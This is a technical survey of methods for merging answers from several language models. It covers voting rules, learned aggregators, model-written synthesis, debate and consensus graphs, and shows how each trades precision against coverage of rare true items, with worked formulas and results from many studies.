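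Their alternative, inverse surprising popularity, uses the same correlations but amplifies the bias in the predictions instead of correcting for it. They also estimate each model's accuracy from correlations and then apply the weights described above. Their methods consistently beat majority voting on two standard benchmarks and a maternal health dataset, and weighted voting with estimated accuracies did best.

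A program can learn the merging rule if it has enough checked answers. Kallem asked three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B) questions from four benchmarks, without supplying any documents. For each answer, the program recorded how similar it was to the other answers, how confident the model was, how well a checking model rated the reasoning, and how accurate the answering model had been on that benchmark. It learned from about 3,200 questions with known answers to predict which of the three answers was right. The best version was a graph attention network, a neural network that treats the answers as linked nodes and learns how much weight to give each link.

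| Method | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 52.2% |
| Five samples from Llama 3, most common answer | 54.6% |
| Best single model on each benchmark | 55.6% |
| Learned rule, logistic regression | 58.0% |
| Learned rule, graph attention network | 60.3% |

Logistic regression, a much simpler method, achieved about half the gain over the best single model. In another version of the learned rule, removing the measures of agreement lowered performance by 5.1 points, while removing the models' confidence and track records lowered it by 3.8. So agreement was the most useful evidence, even though counting votes did worse than choosing the best model.

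These results warrant some caution. One of Kallem's examples describes a correct answer from two models as the minority view, which is impossible in a panel of three. A learned rule also depends on the models and questions it was trained on, so the engineer would have to retrain it whenever a provider updated a model. And because the rule only chooses among the models' answers, it can't help when all three are wrong.

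### Choosing the most central answer

Some outputs, such as an explanation of how to replace the seal, are too long and varied for a program to split into items easily. One option is to choose the answer that is most similar to all the others. Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, call their version HUMBR. It measures the similarity of two answers as

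similarity = α × (similarity of embeddings) + (1 − α) × (overlap in wording)

with α usually at 0.6. The overlap in wording depends on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. HUMBR averages each answer's similarity to the others and returns the one with the highest average. If answers 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, 1 and 3 have 0.5, and 2 and 3 have 0.4, the averages are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.45, so it returns answer 1. If the highest average is below a threshold, it returns nothing and flags the question for a person.

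Fang and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Kallem reports sampling 1,000 questions from the same benchmark, more than it contains, which is another reason for caution about that study. In Fang and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash together supplied eight answers per question. HUMBR's choice was both true and informative 80.3% of the time, compared with 76.5% when a language model picked the most consistent answer and 69.5% for a single answer at temperature zero. Choosing with the help of the answer key would have given 81.5%, so a better way of choosing among the same answers could have added at most 1.2 percentage points.

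HUMBR was also used at Meta to draft interpretations of regulations. Legal experts preferred its drafts to those of human lawyers in 30 of 37 comparisons. However, the experts saw short excerpts in isolation, and the human drafts often looked incomplete because the lawyers had defined their terms elsewhere.

The method relies on true answers clustering together while false ones scatter. It fails when false answers form the largest cluster. Fang and colleagues calculate the risk for four models with four answers each, an error rate of 10% and a threshold of 0.7. If all 16 answers are independent, false answers reach the threshold about once in 100 million questions. If answers from the same model have a correlation of 0.5, it happens about once in 10,000. Even the second estimate is optimistic, because it treats answers from different models as independent.

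HUMBR is also poorly suited to lists of values. If two long answers differ only in whether they give 500 or 5,000 hours for the bearings, their embeddings and wording are nearly identical, so the score barely distinguishes between them. HUMBR also chooses one whole answer, which discards anything found only in the others. ReX-GG loses information in the same way, because seven models grade each other's anonymous lists of triples out of ten and the pipeline keeps only the list with the highest total.

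### Having a model write a synthesis

A language model can instead read all the answers and write a new one. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) tests this on 100 research questions, which the models answer from memory. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 answer independently. An "analyst" model then lists their claims, agreements, conflicts, calculations and named sources, and a "writer" model writes the final answer from the question and these notes, without seeing the original answers. Grok 4.6 plays both roles. Another model scores the result against a detailed list of criteria for each question.

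| Answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 alone | 50.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.8 |
| Grok 4.6 combining the three answers in one step | 69.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 |
| Analyst and writer | 71.0 |

The synthesis was clearly better than two of its three source answers and about as good as the best one. It's also unclear whether the analyst's notes helped. Grok's provider returned two version labels during the tests, and on the 68 questions where both methods ran under the same label, the one-step synthesis scored 1.7 points higher.

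Unlike a majority vote, a synthesis can keep a point that appears in only one model's answer. The final answers met 99.1% of the criteria that all three original answers had met, 85.7% of those that two had met, and 51.1% of those that only one had met. A perfect majority vote would meet all the criteria in the first two groups and none in the third.

The synthesis also met 21 of the 933 criteria that none of the original answers had met. Some of these may reflect inconsistent scoring, but the writer can also add material from its own memory. Additions that match a criterion raise its score. A false addition lowers the score only if a criterion specifically penalizes it, so the scores don't measure how much the writer invents.

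Combining outputs can also introduce claims that no model made. If models return 500 and 5,000 hours for the bearings, a writer might give "500 to 5,000 hours", which would be useless as an instruction. Fang and colleagues avoid synthesis for this reason, arguing that it can conflate conflicting details or obscure important qualifications. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, about New Zealand's structural steel market, the analyst's notes include the warning "Do not combine into a false average without stating methods." Such notes let a reader trace where a claim came from.

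The prompt can make the merging model more likely to add items of its own. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) reproduces a widely used synthesis prompt that instructs the model to offer a refined and comprehensive reply rather than simply replicate the given answers. That may be good advice for an essay, but it is risky for a maintenance schedule. For extraction, the engineer should ask the merging model to label every item with the models that returned it. A program can then compare the result with the original lists and flag any item that appears in none of them.

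### Independent votes and debate

In a debate, models read each other's answers and may revise their own, often over several rounds. This way, one model can correct another. If only C finds the interval in a footnote, A and B would outvote it in a vote, but in a debate they could see C's answer, check the footnote and revise their answers.

Models in a debate may also change their answers without checking, so agreement afterward is weak evidence, as Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment showed. Wu and colleagues point out that how beneficial debate appears also depends on the choice of baselines and rules.

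Some systems let models comment on each other's answers without changing them. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), four models answer a clinical case independently. Each then ranks all four anonymized answers, and a chair model writes the final answer from the case, the answers and the rankings. The original answers can still be used as independent votes, although the rankings may reflect errors that the models share.

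Debate seems more promising for extracting knowledge from documents than for eliciting it from models' memory, because a model can check a disputed item against the text. A cautious approach would be to record the models' independent votes first, then show them only the disputed items with the relevant passages. A changed answer should count as new evidence only if the model can quote the line that led to the change.

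### Voting on parts instead of whole answers

A long answer can be mostly right in every run without being entirely right in any of them. Suppose three models each read ten intervals, and each reading independently has a 90% chance of being right. Each model gets the whole list right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and at least two of the three do so 28% of the time, so a vote on whole lists would usually find no correct majority. A majority vote on each interval separately is right 97.2% of the time, which makes the merged list correct 75% of the time, since it can be right even if every model made a mistake somewhere.

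When a question has more than one correct answer, voting on whole answers can also split the vote among them. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) studies questions about causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. A typical question asks which variables a researcher should control for when estimating the effect of one variable on another, and several sets of variables may be equally valid. If 60% of answers are valid but divide evenly among four sets, each set gets 15% and loses to a single wrong answer with the remaining 40%. Taking more samples makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

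In one experiment, Vaidya and colleagues described 80 causal graphs in words and had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, read each description eight times. Each time, the model wrote down the graph and then answered a question about it. They compared voting on the eight answers with merging the eight graphs into one and having an ordinary program work out the answer from it.

| Description | Vote on final answers | Merge graphs, then solve | At least one of the eight answers is right |
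|---|---|---|---|
| States every link | 37% | 92.8% | 92.2% |
| Describes mechanisms | 29% | 96.7% | 82.4% |
| Tells a story with distracting details | 30% | 83.7% | 88.2% |

The first column of results covers all 240 trials at each level, while the other two cover only the 153 in which at least one graph was readable. Even if merging had failed in all the remaining trials, it would have been right 53% to 62% of the time, well above the vote on final answers. For descriptions of mechanisms, merging was right more often than the best possible choice among the model's own answers. The merged graph matched the original exactly in 67% of trials at this level, but it didn't have to be perfect, because each question depends on only some of the links.

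Some of this gain comes from having a program solve the problem instead of the language model, but the experiment doesn't measure how much. The samples also came from one model, so the experiment doesn't test whether merging graphs from different models would do better.

Another method from Vaidya and colleagues checked each of the eight answers against the graph that came with it and chose the one that passed the most checks. Merging beat this method by 9 and 14 percentage points on the two more direct kinds of description, but on the stories merging scored 83.7% and the checking method 85.6%, too close to tell apart. The merged graph was exactly right in only 17% of trials on the stories, yet the median agreement between the links in different samples was still 0.92. When the model misread a story, it tended to do so the same way each time, so merging kept the mistake.

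### Keeping the probabilities

A vote usually marks each item as in or out, which discards how strong the support was. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, kept this information when they combined language models with statistical programs that learn causal graphs from data. For each pair of variables, they stored four probabilities that sum to 1: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, a link of unknown direction, and no link. They averaged 18 responses (three repetitions of two prompts for each of Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini), then averaged the result with that of the statistical programs. The language models saw only names or short descriptions of the variables, so they answered from memory.

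The statistical programs found 80% of the true links and gave 77% of those the right direction. The language models found 60% and gave 96% of those the right direction. Averaging their probabilities favors the direction given by the more certain source. If the statistical programs give 0.5 to each direction and the language models give 0.9 to one and 0.1 to the other, the averages are 0.7 and 0.3. Combining the two sources corrected the direction of 210 of the 312 true links that the statistical programs had got wrong or left uncertain.

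The combined graph had a higher F1 score than the better of the two sources in 22 of 26 test networks, with an average gain of 0.056. The average score was 0.760 with all three language models, compared with 0.714 with GPT-4.1-mini alone. These results show that the sources complement each other, but not how much the probabilities contributed, because Kitson and Constantinou don't compare their method with a simple yes-or-no vote on each link.

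However, the probabilities are useful for preventing loops in the merged graph. A causal graph of this kind can't contain a loop, in which a variable ends up affecting itself, but an average of several graphs can. Kitson and Constantinou discard links whose total probability is below 0.3 and add the rest in order of probability, skipping any that would complete a loop. Yes-or-no votes alone would provide no basis for choosing which link in the loop to leave out.

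The engineer can similarly store the votes next to each interval. If two intervals for the same part conflict, she can see which has more support, and if she has time to look up only ten items, she can start with those that barely passed. But she shouldn't read two votes out of three as a 67% chance of being right. Kitson and Constantinou give the same warning about their own numbers, which measure support among the sources. They haven't compared these numbers with how often the links are true.

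## What consensus does to coverage

Requiring models to agree removes true items as well as false ones. The loss of true items can be small or very large, depending mainly on how often a single model finds them.

### How many true items a vote keeps

Suppose n models work independently and each has the same probability r of reporting a particular true item. The chance that exactly j of them report it is C(n, j) rʲ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j models out of n. A k-of-n rule keeps the item if j is at least k, so

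chance of keeping the item = Σ C(n, j) rʲ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

For three models, this gives 1 − (1 − r)³ for the union, 3r²(1 − r) + r³ for the majority rule and r³ for the intersection.

| Item | Chance that one model reports it | Union | Majority | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, prominent | 90% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| True, usually found | 70% | 97.3% | 78.4% | 34.3% |
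| True, often missed | 40% | 78.4% | 35.2% | 6.4% |
| True, obscure | 20% | 48.8% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| False | 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |

The same formula applies to true and false items, so a vote can separate them only if models report the true ones more often. When each model finds a true item 70% of the time, the majority rule keeps more true items than a single model would and removes most of the false ones.

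As in Condorcet's theorem, a majority of three keeps more items than a single model (3r² − 2r³ > r) only when r, the chance that one model finds an item, is between ½ and 1. Majority voting therefore raises the coverage of items that models usually find and lowers it for items that they find less than half the time. Adding models increases this loss. At r = 0.4, a majority of three keeps 35.2% of the items, a majority of five 31.7%, and a majority of eleven 24.7%. The items lost are often the specialist ones, such as an interval in a footnote or a fact that few web pages mention.

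Average coverage can hide this loss. Suppose each of three models finds half of the true items 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time, for an average of 60%. A majority vote would keep 99% of the first half and 16% of the second, for an average of 57%. The average barely changes, but the merged list loses many of the items that were hardest to find.

A lower threshold avoids much of the loss in coverage. With five models and a threshold of two votes, the rule keeps 66% of the items that each model finds 40% of the time, and it raises the coverage of any item that a single model finds more than about 13% of the time. But it would also keep 8.1% of the false items in the table, compared with 2.8% under a majority of three.

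### Counts from real votes

The formula assumes that models err independently and that r is the same for every item. Neither assumption is exactly right, but the predictions can still be close. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a language model checks answers about European heart disease guidelines for hallucinations. An audit confirmed 59 hallucinations. In one setup, a single run found 41% of them on average, and the formula predicts the combined results of three runs quite well.

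| Hallucinations found by | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| At least one run | 47 | 47 |
| At least two runs | 22 | 20 |
| All three runs | 4 | 6 |

A majority rule would have discarded 27 of the 47 correct findings. The audit covered only answers that some run had flagged, so every run may have missed other hallucinations. Requiring at least three of four different setups to flag an answer also reduced coverage, retaining only 64% of the confirmed hallucinations, and about half of the remaining flags were still false alarms.

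Votes from different models can depart further from the formula because the models miss some of the same things, which makes the union smaller than predicted and the intersection larger. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two models searched for 150 known errors. One found 56 and the other 64. If their results had been statistically independent, they would have found about 96 errors between them, including 24 that both found. They actually found 85, including 35 that both found.

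The second model was still useful, since two reviews by the first model found only 64 errors. But on the 145 where all the reviews had worked, two reviews by the second model found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the benefit of adding a model may just come from adding a better one.

### Thousands of statements and almost no overlap

Specialist knowledge elicited from memory provides a more extreme case. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, tried to extract as much as possible of what language models know about deep learning, machine learning systems and probabilistic methods. Each item was a statement of a fact, a principle or a procedure, such as the default settings of a common training algorithm. They compared four strategies for asking:

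- Sequential: ask for a list, then keep asking "What else?"
- Reflective: show the model its list so far, ask what is missing, and have it fill the gaps.
- Taxonomy: divide the subject into branches and each branch into smaller ones, then question the model about each of the smallest branches separately.
- Multi-perspective: have the model invent several kinds of expert, then ask for new points from each expert's point of view.

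Each run lasted at most 15 rounds. It stopped earlier if a round added fewer than three new statements, lengthened the list by less than 1%, or produced less than 10% new material.

With Llama 3.1 405B, a taxonomy of 25 small branches yielded about 21 times as many valid statements as asking "What else?", and 20 invented experts yielded about 15 times as many. The experts were more token-efficient for budgets below about 100,000 tokens. To get better coverage from the models' memory, improving the questions is therefore a better first step than adding models, because no merging rule can recover a statement that no model produced.

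Yang and colleagues then filtered the statements in three stages. First, a program converted each statement into an embedding and merged any two with a similarity above 0.92. Second, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, decided whether one statement in each pair with a similarity between 0.70 and 0.92 was redundant. Third, the same model audited each remaining statement and removed generic remarks, fragments and comments about the field. In a test with three sizes of Llama, the first two stages removed only 2.9% of the statements on average, and the audit removed 14.0% of the rest.

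To compare model families, they used the 25-branch taxonomy with three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, and a 7B model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. They merged the three lists using the same matching rules and defined a model's recall as the fraction of the merged list that the model had produced.

| Subject | Llama | Qwen | DeepSeek | Sum | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 2,674 | 3,405 | 2,915 | 8,994 | 8,919 |
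| Machine learning systems | 2,817 | 3,459 | 3,414 | 9,690 | 9,493 |
| Probabilistic methods | 2,208 | 4,046 | 3,253 | 9,507 | 9,373 |

The last two columns are nearly equal. When two models return the same statement, the sum counts it twice and the union counts it once. For deep learning, the difference is 75, so at most 75 of the 8,919 statements came from more than one model. A majority vote would have deleted more than 99% of that list, and about 98% and 99% of the lists for the other two subjects.

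Recall, as defined here, is therefore almost the same as a model's share of the total output. Qwen has the highest recall because it wrote the most statements that passed the audit. Yang and colleagues also report a "knowledge scaling law", in which average recall rises from 27.3% for the smallest Llama to 39.0% for the largest. The larger models produced more valid statements, but recall doesn't measure how much of the subject any of them covered.

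### Did the models really know different things?

The models' knowledge probably differs far less than their lists do. The lists from the three sizes of Llama, which share a developer and a family, also had very little in common. Their recalls on deep learning add up to 103.0%, where 100% would mean no overlap. For a general version of Qwen 2.5 7B and a version specialized for programming, the recalls add up to 99.9%. Two models with the same origin must know many of the same basic facts about deep learning, so most of the missing overlap must come from how the models chose and worded their statements, and from how the pipeline matched them.

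Matching was strict, because the judge had to treat two statements as distinct if one gave more specific details than the other. By this rule, "replace the shaft seal every 8,000 hours" and "replace the shaft seal every 8,000 hours and inspect the housing" are separate items with one vote each, although both support the same interval. The models may also have divided the subject into different branches, and so partly answered different questions.

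Yang and colleagues varied the upper threshold between 0.90 and 0.94 and the lower one between 0.65 and 0.75, and recall changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. They explain that few pairs fell between the thresholds because nearly all were either clearly the same or clearly different. This shows that the ranking of the models is stable, but the threshold changes were small and the judge's instructions stayed the same. A looser definition of a match, or splitting the statements into smaller facts, might have produced much more overlap.

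Counts can also depend heavily on how a match is defined. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) checked whether the subjects of extracted triples appeared in a company's report. Strict text matching labelled 65.2% of them as hallucinations. When a language model also checked the apparent failures, the figure fell to 1.6%, because the extraction had usually found the right entity but written its name differently. Short, standardized items are easier to match than sentences. Giordano and Razniewski found an exact overlap of 0.27 between different models for entity names, far more than Yang and colleagues found for statements.

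The audit also tested relevance more than truth. Its instructions required statements to be factually correct, but the auditing model had no source to check them against, only its own memory. Yang and colleagues had machine learning researchers review 96 statements, half of which the audit had approved. The researchers agreed with 47 of the 48 approvals and would have accepted 9 of the 48 statements that the audit rejected. Of the 56 statements they accepted, they confirmed 45 as correct and called the other 11 "niche but plausible". The study reports no factual errors among the 56, but a convincing hallucination about an obscure topic could also seem niche but plausible.

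Statements also tend to get worse as an extraction run goes on. In deep learning, 96.4% of the statements from the programming version of Qwen passed the audit at the start, and 86.4% passed at the end. The general version's pass rate fell more slowly, from 92.3% to 89.2%. The statements added in later rounds therefore need more checking than the early ones.

### Keeping only what is unanimous

Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, measured how a very strict consensus rule affects precision and coverage. They gave a language model the names and descriptions of a set of variables and asked which causal arrows between them must exist and which can't. They asked five times and kept only the arrows that appeared in all five answers. A statistical program then used the results to help work out the direction of the links it had found in data.

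They tested this on 54 graphs of 5, 10 or 15 concepts, built from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from the web. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the unanimous vote kept 476 constraints and left one graph with none. With GPT-5 mini, it kept only 129 and left 11 graphs with none. The prompt and the rule were identical, so the coverage of a unanimous vote depends heavily on the model used.

The table compares a typical single answer from Gemini with the unanimous set. It leaves out cases with no constraints of the relevant kind.

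| Constraints | Number per graph | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required arrows, single answer | 14.7 | 47% | 52% |
| Required arrows, unanimous | 5.0 | 54% | 29% |
| Forbidden arrows, single answer | 20.8 | 95% | 31% |
| Forbidden arrows, unanimous | 4.6 | 99% | 13% |

For the required arrows, unanimity removed almost half of the coverage and raised precision by only 8 points. Nearly half of the arrows that appeared in all five answers were still wrong. If each answer had contained a random 52% of the true arrows, only 4% would have appeared in all five. Instead, 29% did, because the model produces some arrows almost every time and others rarely. It also repeats many of its mistakes, which is why unanimity raised precision so little.

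Li and Russo had good reason to be cautious because their program treats the constraints as facts. When the constraints were poor and the statistical evidence was good, adding them lowered the final graph's F1 score by an average of 0.12. Overall, the few unanimous constraints still raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.81 on the smallest graphs and from 0.63 to 0.65 on the largest. Statistical data supplied most of the graph, so gaps in the model's answers did limited harm. Nothing fills those gaps when the model's answers are the only source, as in Giordano and Razniewski's intersections, which were about 60% shorter than a single run.

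### Consensus graphs

Consensus can also increase the number of true items in an answer. The best evidence comes from Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, who merge several long answers with a structure called a consensus graph. It works as follows:

1. Ask one model the same question five times.
2. Line up the words of the five answers with the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare protein sequences. It finds the alignment with the best score, adding points for matching words and subtracting them for mismatches and gaps.
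3. Turn each stretch of words that all five answers share into a "consensus node".
4. Between these nodes, have a second language model group the passages that mean the same thing. Each group becomes a "disagreement node", with a weight equal to the share of answers that contain it.
5. Go through the graph in order and keep the text of every node whose weight is at least a threshold, τ.
6. Have the second model repair the grammar, or decline to answer if the remaining text is too fragmented.

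This is a k-of-n rule for phrases. With five answers, τ = 0.3 keeps text that appears in at least two of them, and τ = 0.5 keeps text that appears in at least three.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 100 people, written from memory. A language model split each biography into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. The counts in the table are averages per biography written.

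| Source of the biography | Precision | True claims | False claims | Biographies written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, average single answer | 68.1% | 19.2 | 8.5 | 97% |
| At least two of five | 71.5% | 20.8 | 6.0 | 92% |
| At least three of five | 79.5% | 17.5 | 3.0 | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, average single answer | 64.1% | 16.4 | 6.5 | 59% |
| At least two of five | 82.7% | 22.2 | 2.7 | 46% |
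| At least three of five | 84.5% | 18.4 | 1.8 | 43% |
| OLMo 2 32B, average single answer | 74.0% | 26.0 | 7.8 | 98% |
| At least two of five | 81.5% | 26.8 | 4.6 | 92% |
| At least three of five | 86.2% | 18.7 | 2.8 | 83% |

With a threshold of two votes, the merged biographies had more true claims and fewer false ones than single answers did. Counting the biographies that the method declined to write removes some of this advantage. Per person requested, the number of true claims was then 3% higher for Qwen, 6% higher for Llama and 2% lower for OLMo. False claims fell by a third to two thirds, so the threshold was still well worth using. With a threshold of three votes, true claims per person requested were 18% to 39% lower than for single answers. The formula predicts this pattern, because requiring two votes out of five helps all but the rarest items, while requiring three penalizes any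 item with less than a 50% chance of appearing in a single answer.

The refusals were mostly sensible, since Qwen's answers averaged only 31% precision when the two-vote rule produced no biography from them.

A smaller test with ten answers per person covers a wider range of thresholds. It used Qwen 2.5 72B and 25 people.

| Minimum number of answers | Precision | True claims | False claims | Biographies written |
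|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 47% | 20.8 | 30.4 | 100% |
| 2 of 10 | 49% | 16.7 | 14.5 | 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 67% | 13.9 | 4.8 | 84% |
| 5 of 10 | 79% | 11.9 | 2.2 | 80% |
| 7 of 10 | 81% | 9.6 | 1.7 | 76% |

Most of the benefit of voting comes from the first few votes. Going from one vote to three removes 84% of the false claims and a third of the true ones. Going from three to seven removes about another third of the true claims, but few false ones are left by then.

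In one of their examples, five biographies of the footballer Roman Pavlyuchenko gave five different birth dates, all wrong, and a majority vote would remove them all. Several correctly gave 2008 as the year he moved to Tottenham Hotspur. But most also said he started out in Spartak Moscow's youth academy, which is false, and a majority vote would keep that claim.

The best threshold depends on how well known the subject is. Ghosh and colleagues grouped people by how often readers visited their Wikipedia pages. For the most popular group, a threshold of 0.1 added many true claims and hardly any false ones. For the least popular, a high threshold worked better because much of the text that appeared only once was invented. This makes it hard to choose a threshold for specialist knowledge. On obscure subjects, a strict vote removes more true items than it does on well-known ones, and a lenient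 vote admits more false items, so no threshold solves the problem by itself.

The method also used 82% fewer tokens from the second model than a rival method that splits every answer into claims, and its precision was similar. However, the rival's answers contained 27 true claims on average, compared with 19 for the consensus graphs. The grammar step altered few claims. Across 100 biographies, it dropped five, changed two and added two.

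All the answers in each graph came from one model. This affects the algorithm as well as the statistics, because repeated answers from one model tend to share an outline and phrases, which makes them easy to align. Answers from different companies' models would probably share fewer phrases, so the second model would have to do more of the matching. Ghosh and colleagues leave that case to future work.

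### Checking the union instead of voting

Votes are a cheap substitute for checking, so one way to protect coverage is to keep the union and check every item in it. If a checker accepts a share s of the true items and rejects a share d of the false ones, the chances of survival are

true item: s × [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ]

false item: (1 − d) × [1 − (1 − f)ⁿ]

where f is the chance that one model reports the false item. Suppose there are three models and the checker is right 90% of the time on both kinds of item.

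| Item | Majority vote | Union, then check |
|---|---|---|
| True, each model finds it 70% of the time | 78.4% | 87.6% |
| True, each model finds it 40% of the time | 35.2% | 70.6% |
| False, each model reports it 10% of the time | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The checker lets through about as many false items as the vote does, but it keeps twice as many of the items that models often miss. This comparison assumes that the checker is as accurate on obscure items as on common ones, which is more reasonable if it can read the relevant passage of the manual than if it relies on memory.

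*Noise or Nuance* (2025) compares checking with a form of consensus in building a knowledge base. The unfiltered output had a precision of 10.1% and a coverage of 31.0%. After a language model judged each triple, precision rose to 43.8% and coverage fell only to 30.5%. These figures imply that the judge removed about 86% of the false triples and less than 2% of the correct ones. Having a language model write a consensus version raised precision to only 14.7%, but it also raised coverage to 34.1%, which the study says may be because the model added triples of its own. More than half of the triples the judge kept were still wrong, so they would need another check before anyone relied on them.

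Other results favour checking by smaller margins. In *AutoSpecNER* (2026), which extracts specifications from vehicle advertisements, having a model verify its own output raised precision and slightly lowered coverage. The F1 score rose from 0.375 to 0.409 for one small model and from 0.473 to 0.481 for another. On 4,800 questions about causal graphs, Vaidya and colleagues found that the answer that passed the most checks was right 58.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the answer chosen by vote.

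Checking can't recover an item that no model returned. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives this as the limit of its method, since a claim missed during extraction never reaches the verifier. When the models work from a document, a program can look for such gaps. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) first marks every passage that states a rule, then extracts the rules and discards any whose supporting quotation doesn't closely match the document. If no remaining rule covers at least half of a marked passage, the passage goes back for another extraction. The same approach would find a maintenance interval that all three models had skipped, if the first step had marked the sentence. It doesn't work when models answer from memory, because there are no passages to mark.

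### Ranking items and reviewing the doubtful ones

A list can also keep every item and show how much support each one has. In *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (2026), three agents (programs in which a language model decides each next step) search a knowledge graph for answers to a question. The system keeps all their results and ranks each by how many agents found it. On one set of biomedical questions, the top result was correct 48.2% of the time, compared with 26.3% when the same results were in random order. Ranking made less difference to the first 20 results, which contained 69.5% of the correct answers with ranking and 67.5% without it.

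Ranking also makes unions practical when the number of answers is limited. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence of LLMs for Robust Biomedical QA* (2025) pooled the answers of different combinations of 13 models and sorted them by the models' relevance scores, because only the first five answers counted. Each model alone did worse than the larger unions. Without ranking, mistakes could easily have filled those five places.

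How much to keep depends on how the list will be used. *Knowledge Graphs Generation from Cultural Heritage Texts* (2025) recommends models with high coverage if people will correct the output, because deleting a wrong triple is less work than creating a missing one. It recommends high precision if another program will use the output without supervision. *ABCD-LINK* (2025) similarly finds that, for links between documents, keeping only those that two methods both suggest is useful as a cautious filter but misses too many to be a good general rule.

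An engineer with limited time could accept the items that at least two models returned and review only those with a single vote. Suppose a manual contains 100 true intervals, each of which a model finds 70% of the time, and there are 100 possible false ones, each of which a model reports 10% of the time. With three models, she would accept about 78 true intervals and 3 false ones. Another 43 items would have one vote, 19 of them true, and checking them against the manual would raise her coverage from 78% to 97%. The review adds more coverage when the models miss more. If they find each true interval only 40% of the time, she would have about 68 items to check, 43 of them true, and her coverage would rise from 35% to 78%. In document extraction, the review would also catch extra table rows that only one model had added.

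This plan works only if the list of single-vote items is short enough to review. In Yang and colleagues' deep learning list, at least 8,844 of the 8,919 statements had one vote. That is too many to check by hand, and there is no manual to check them against. A better first step would be to split the statements into smaller facts and match those by meaning, because many of the single votes probably support facts that another model stated in different words. The engineer could then use a search engine or reference books to check the statements she plans to use, and leave the others marked as unconfirmed.

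## Results on extraction from documents

When models extract items from a document, researchers can check each item against the text, so this setting allows the most direct tests of consensus. Most of these tests come from medicine and biology, where reviewers compile tables of values from many published papers.

How well a panel seems to do depends on which outcome the study measures, and papers often mix three: accuracy on the items the models agree on, accuracy on all items, and stability. Suppose three models each extract the same 100 values from an engineer's manuals. They agree on 80, and 78 of those are right. Accuracy on agreed items is 97.5%, but the panel has supplied only 78 of the 100 correct values she needs. Accuracy on all items, which requires answers for the other 20 too, would probably be lower, because models tend to disagree about the difficult ones. Neither figure measures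 stability, which is how little the merged table changes when she runs the panel again.

### Seven models reading 18 papers

The most detailed test of repeated extraction comes from Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*. They tried to reproduce a table of measurements from a 2006 review by Niederer and two colleagues, showing how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein in heart muscle. Through the models' public chat websites, they had seven models read 18 of the original papers five times each, using an expert-written prompt. For each of 39 experimental conditions, each model had to report seven values: the species, the temperature, the troponin preparation, the measurement method, the magnesium concentration and two forms of the binding constant.

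On average across the models, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs, 19.2% were right in only some runs, and 4.4% were wrong in all five. In the table, the majority column gives the share of values that a model got right in at least three of its five runs.

| Model | Worst run | Best run | Spread (points) | Majority of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 96.7% | 2.6 | 96.7% |
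| GLM-5.1 | 80.2% | 93.4% | 13.2 | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.4% | 92.7% | 3.3 | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0% | 93.8% | 4.8 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 79.9% | 91.9% | 12.1 | 89.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.4% | 95.2% | 16.8 | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 75.5% | 93.0% | 17.6 | 87.9% |

A single run can be misleading. Kimi K2.6 was the least accurate of the seven models in the second set of runs and the most accurate in the third. Romanov and colleagues therefore recommend running each prompt at least five times and reporting the majority answer.

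A majority vote across runs was right on 91.4% of the values on average, compared with 89.1% for a single run. It couldn't correct the 4.4% that a model got wrong every time. The averages imply that 15.0% of all values were right in three or four runs and 4.2% in only one or two, so the vote was right on nearly four-fifths of the unstable values. Kimi gained the most, about 6.5 points over its average run, and Gemini gained nothing.

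These scores measure coverage more than precision, because they count only the values in the reference table and ignore anything extra. GPT-5.5 found 99.5% of the expected rows but added 2.7 surplus rows for each expected row, or about 105 in total. Opus 4.7 found 95.4% and added 1.9 per expected row, and Kimi found 89.2% and added 3.6. The surplus rows contained real data from the papers, but not data that answered the question. Counting each one as an error would put GPT-5.5's precision on rows at about 27%. Someone building a database would have to filter out the surplus rows, so a model that finds slightly less but adds fewer of them might save time.

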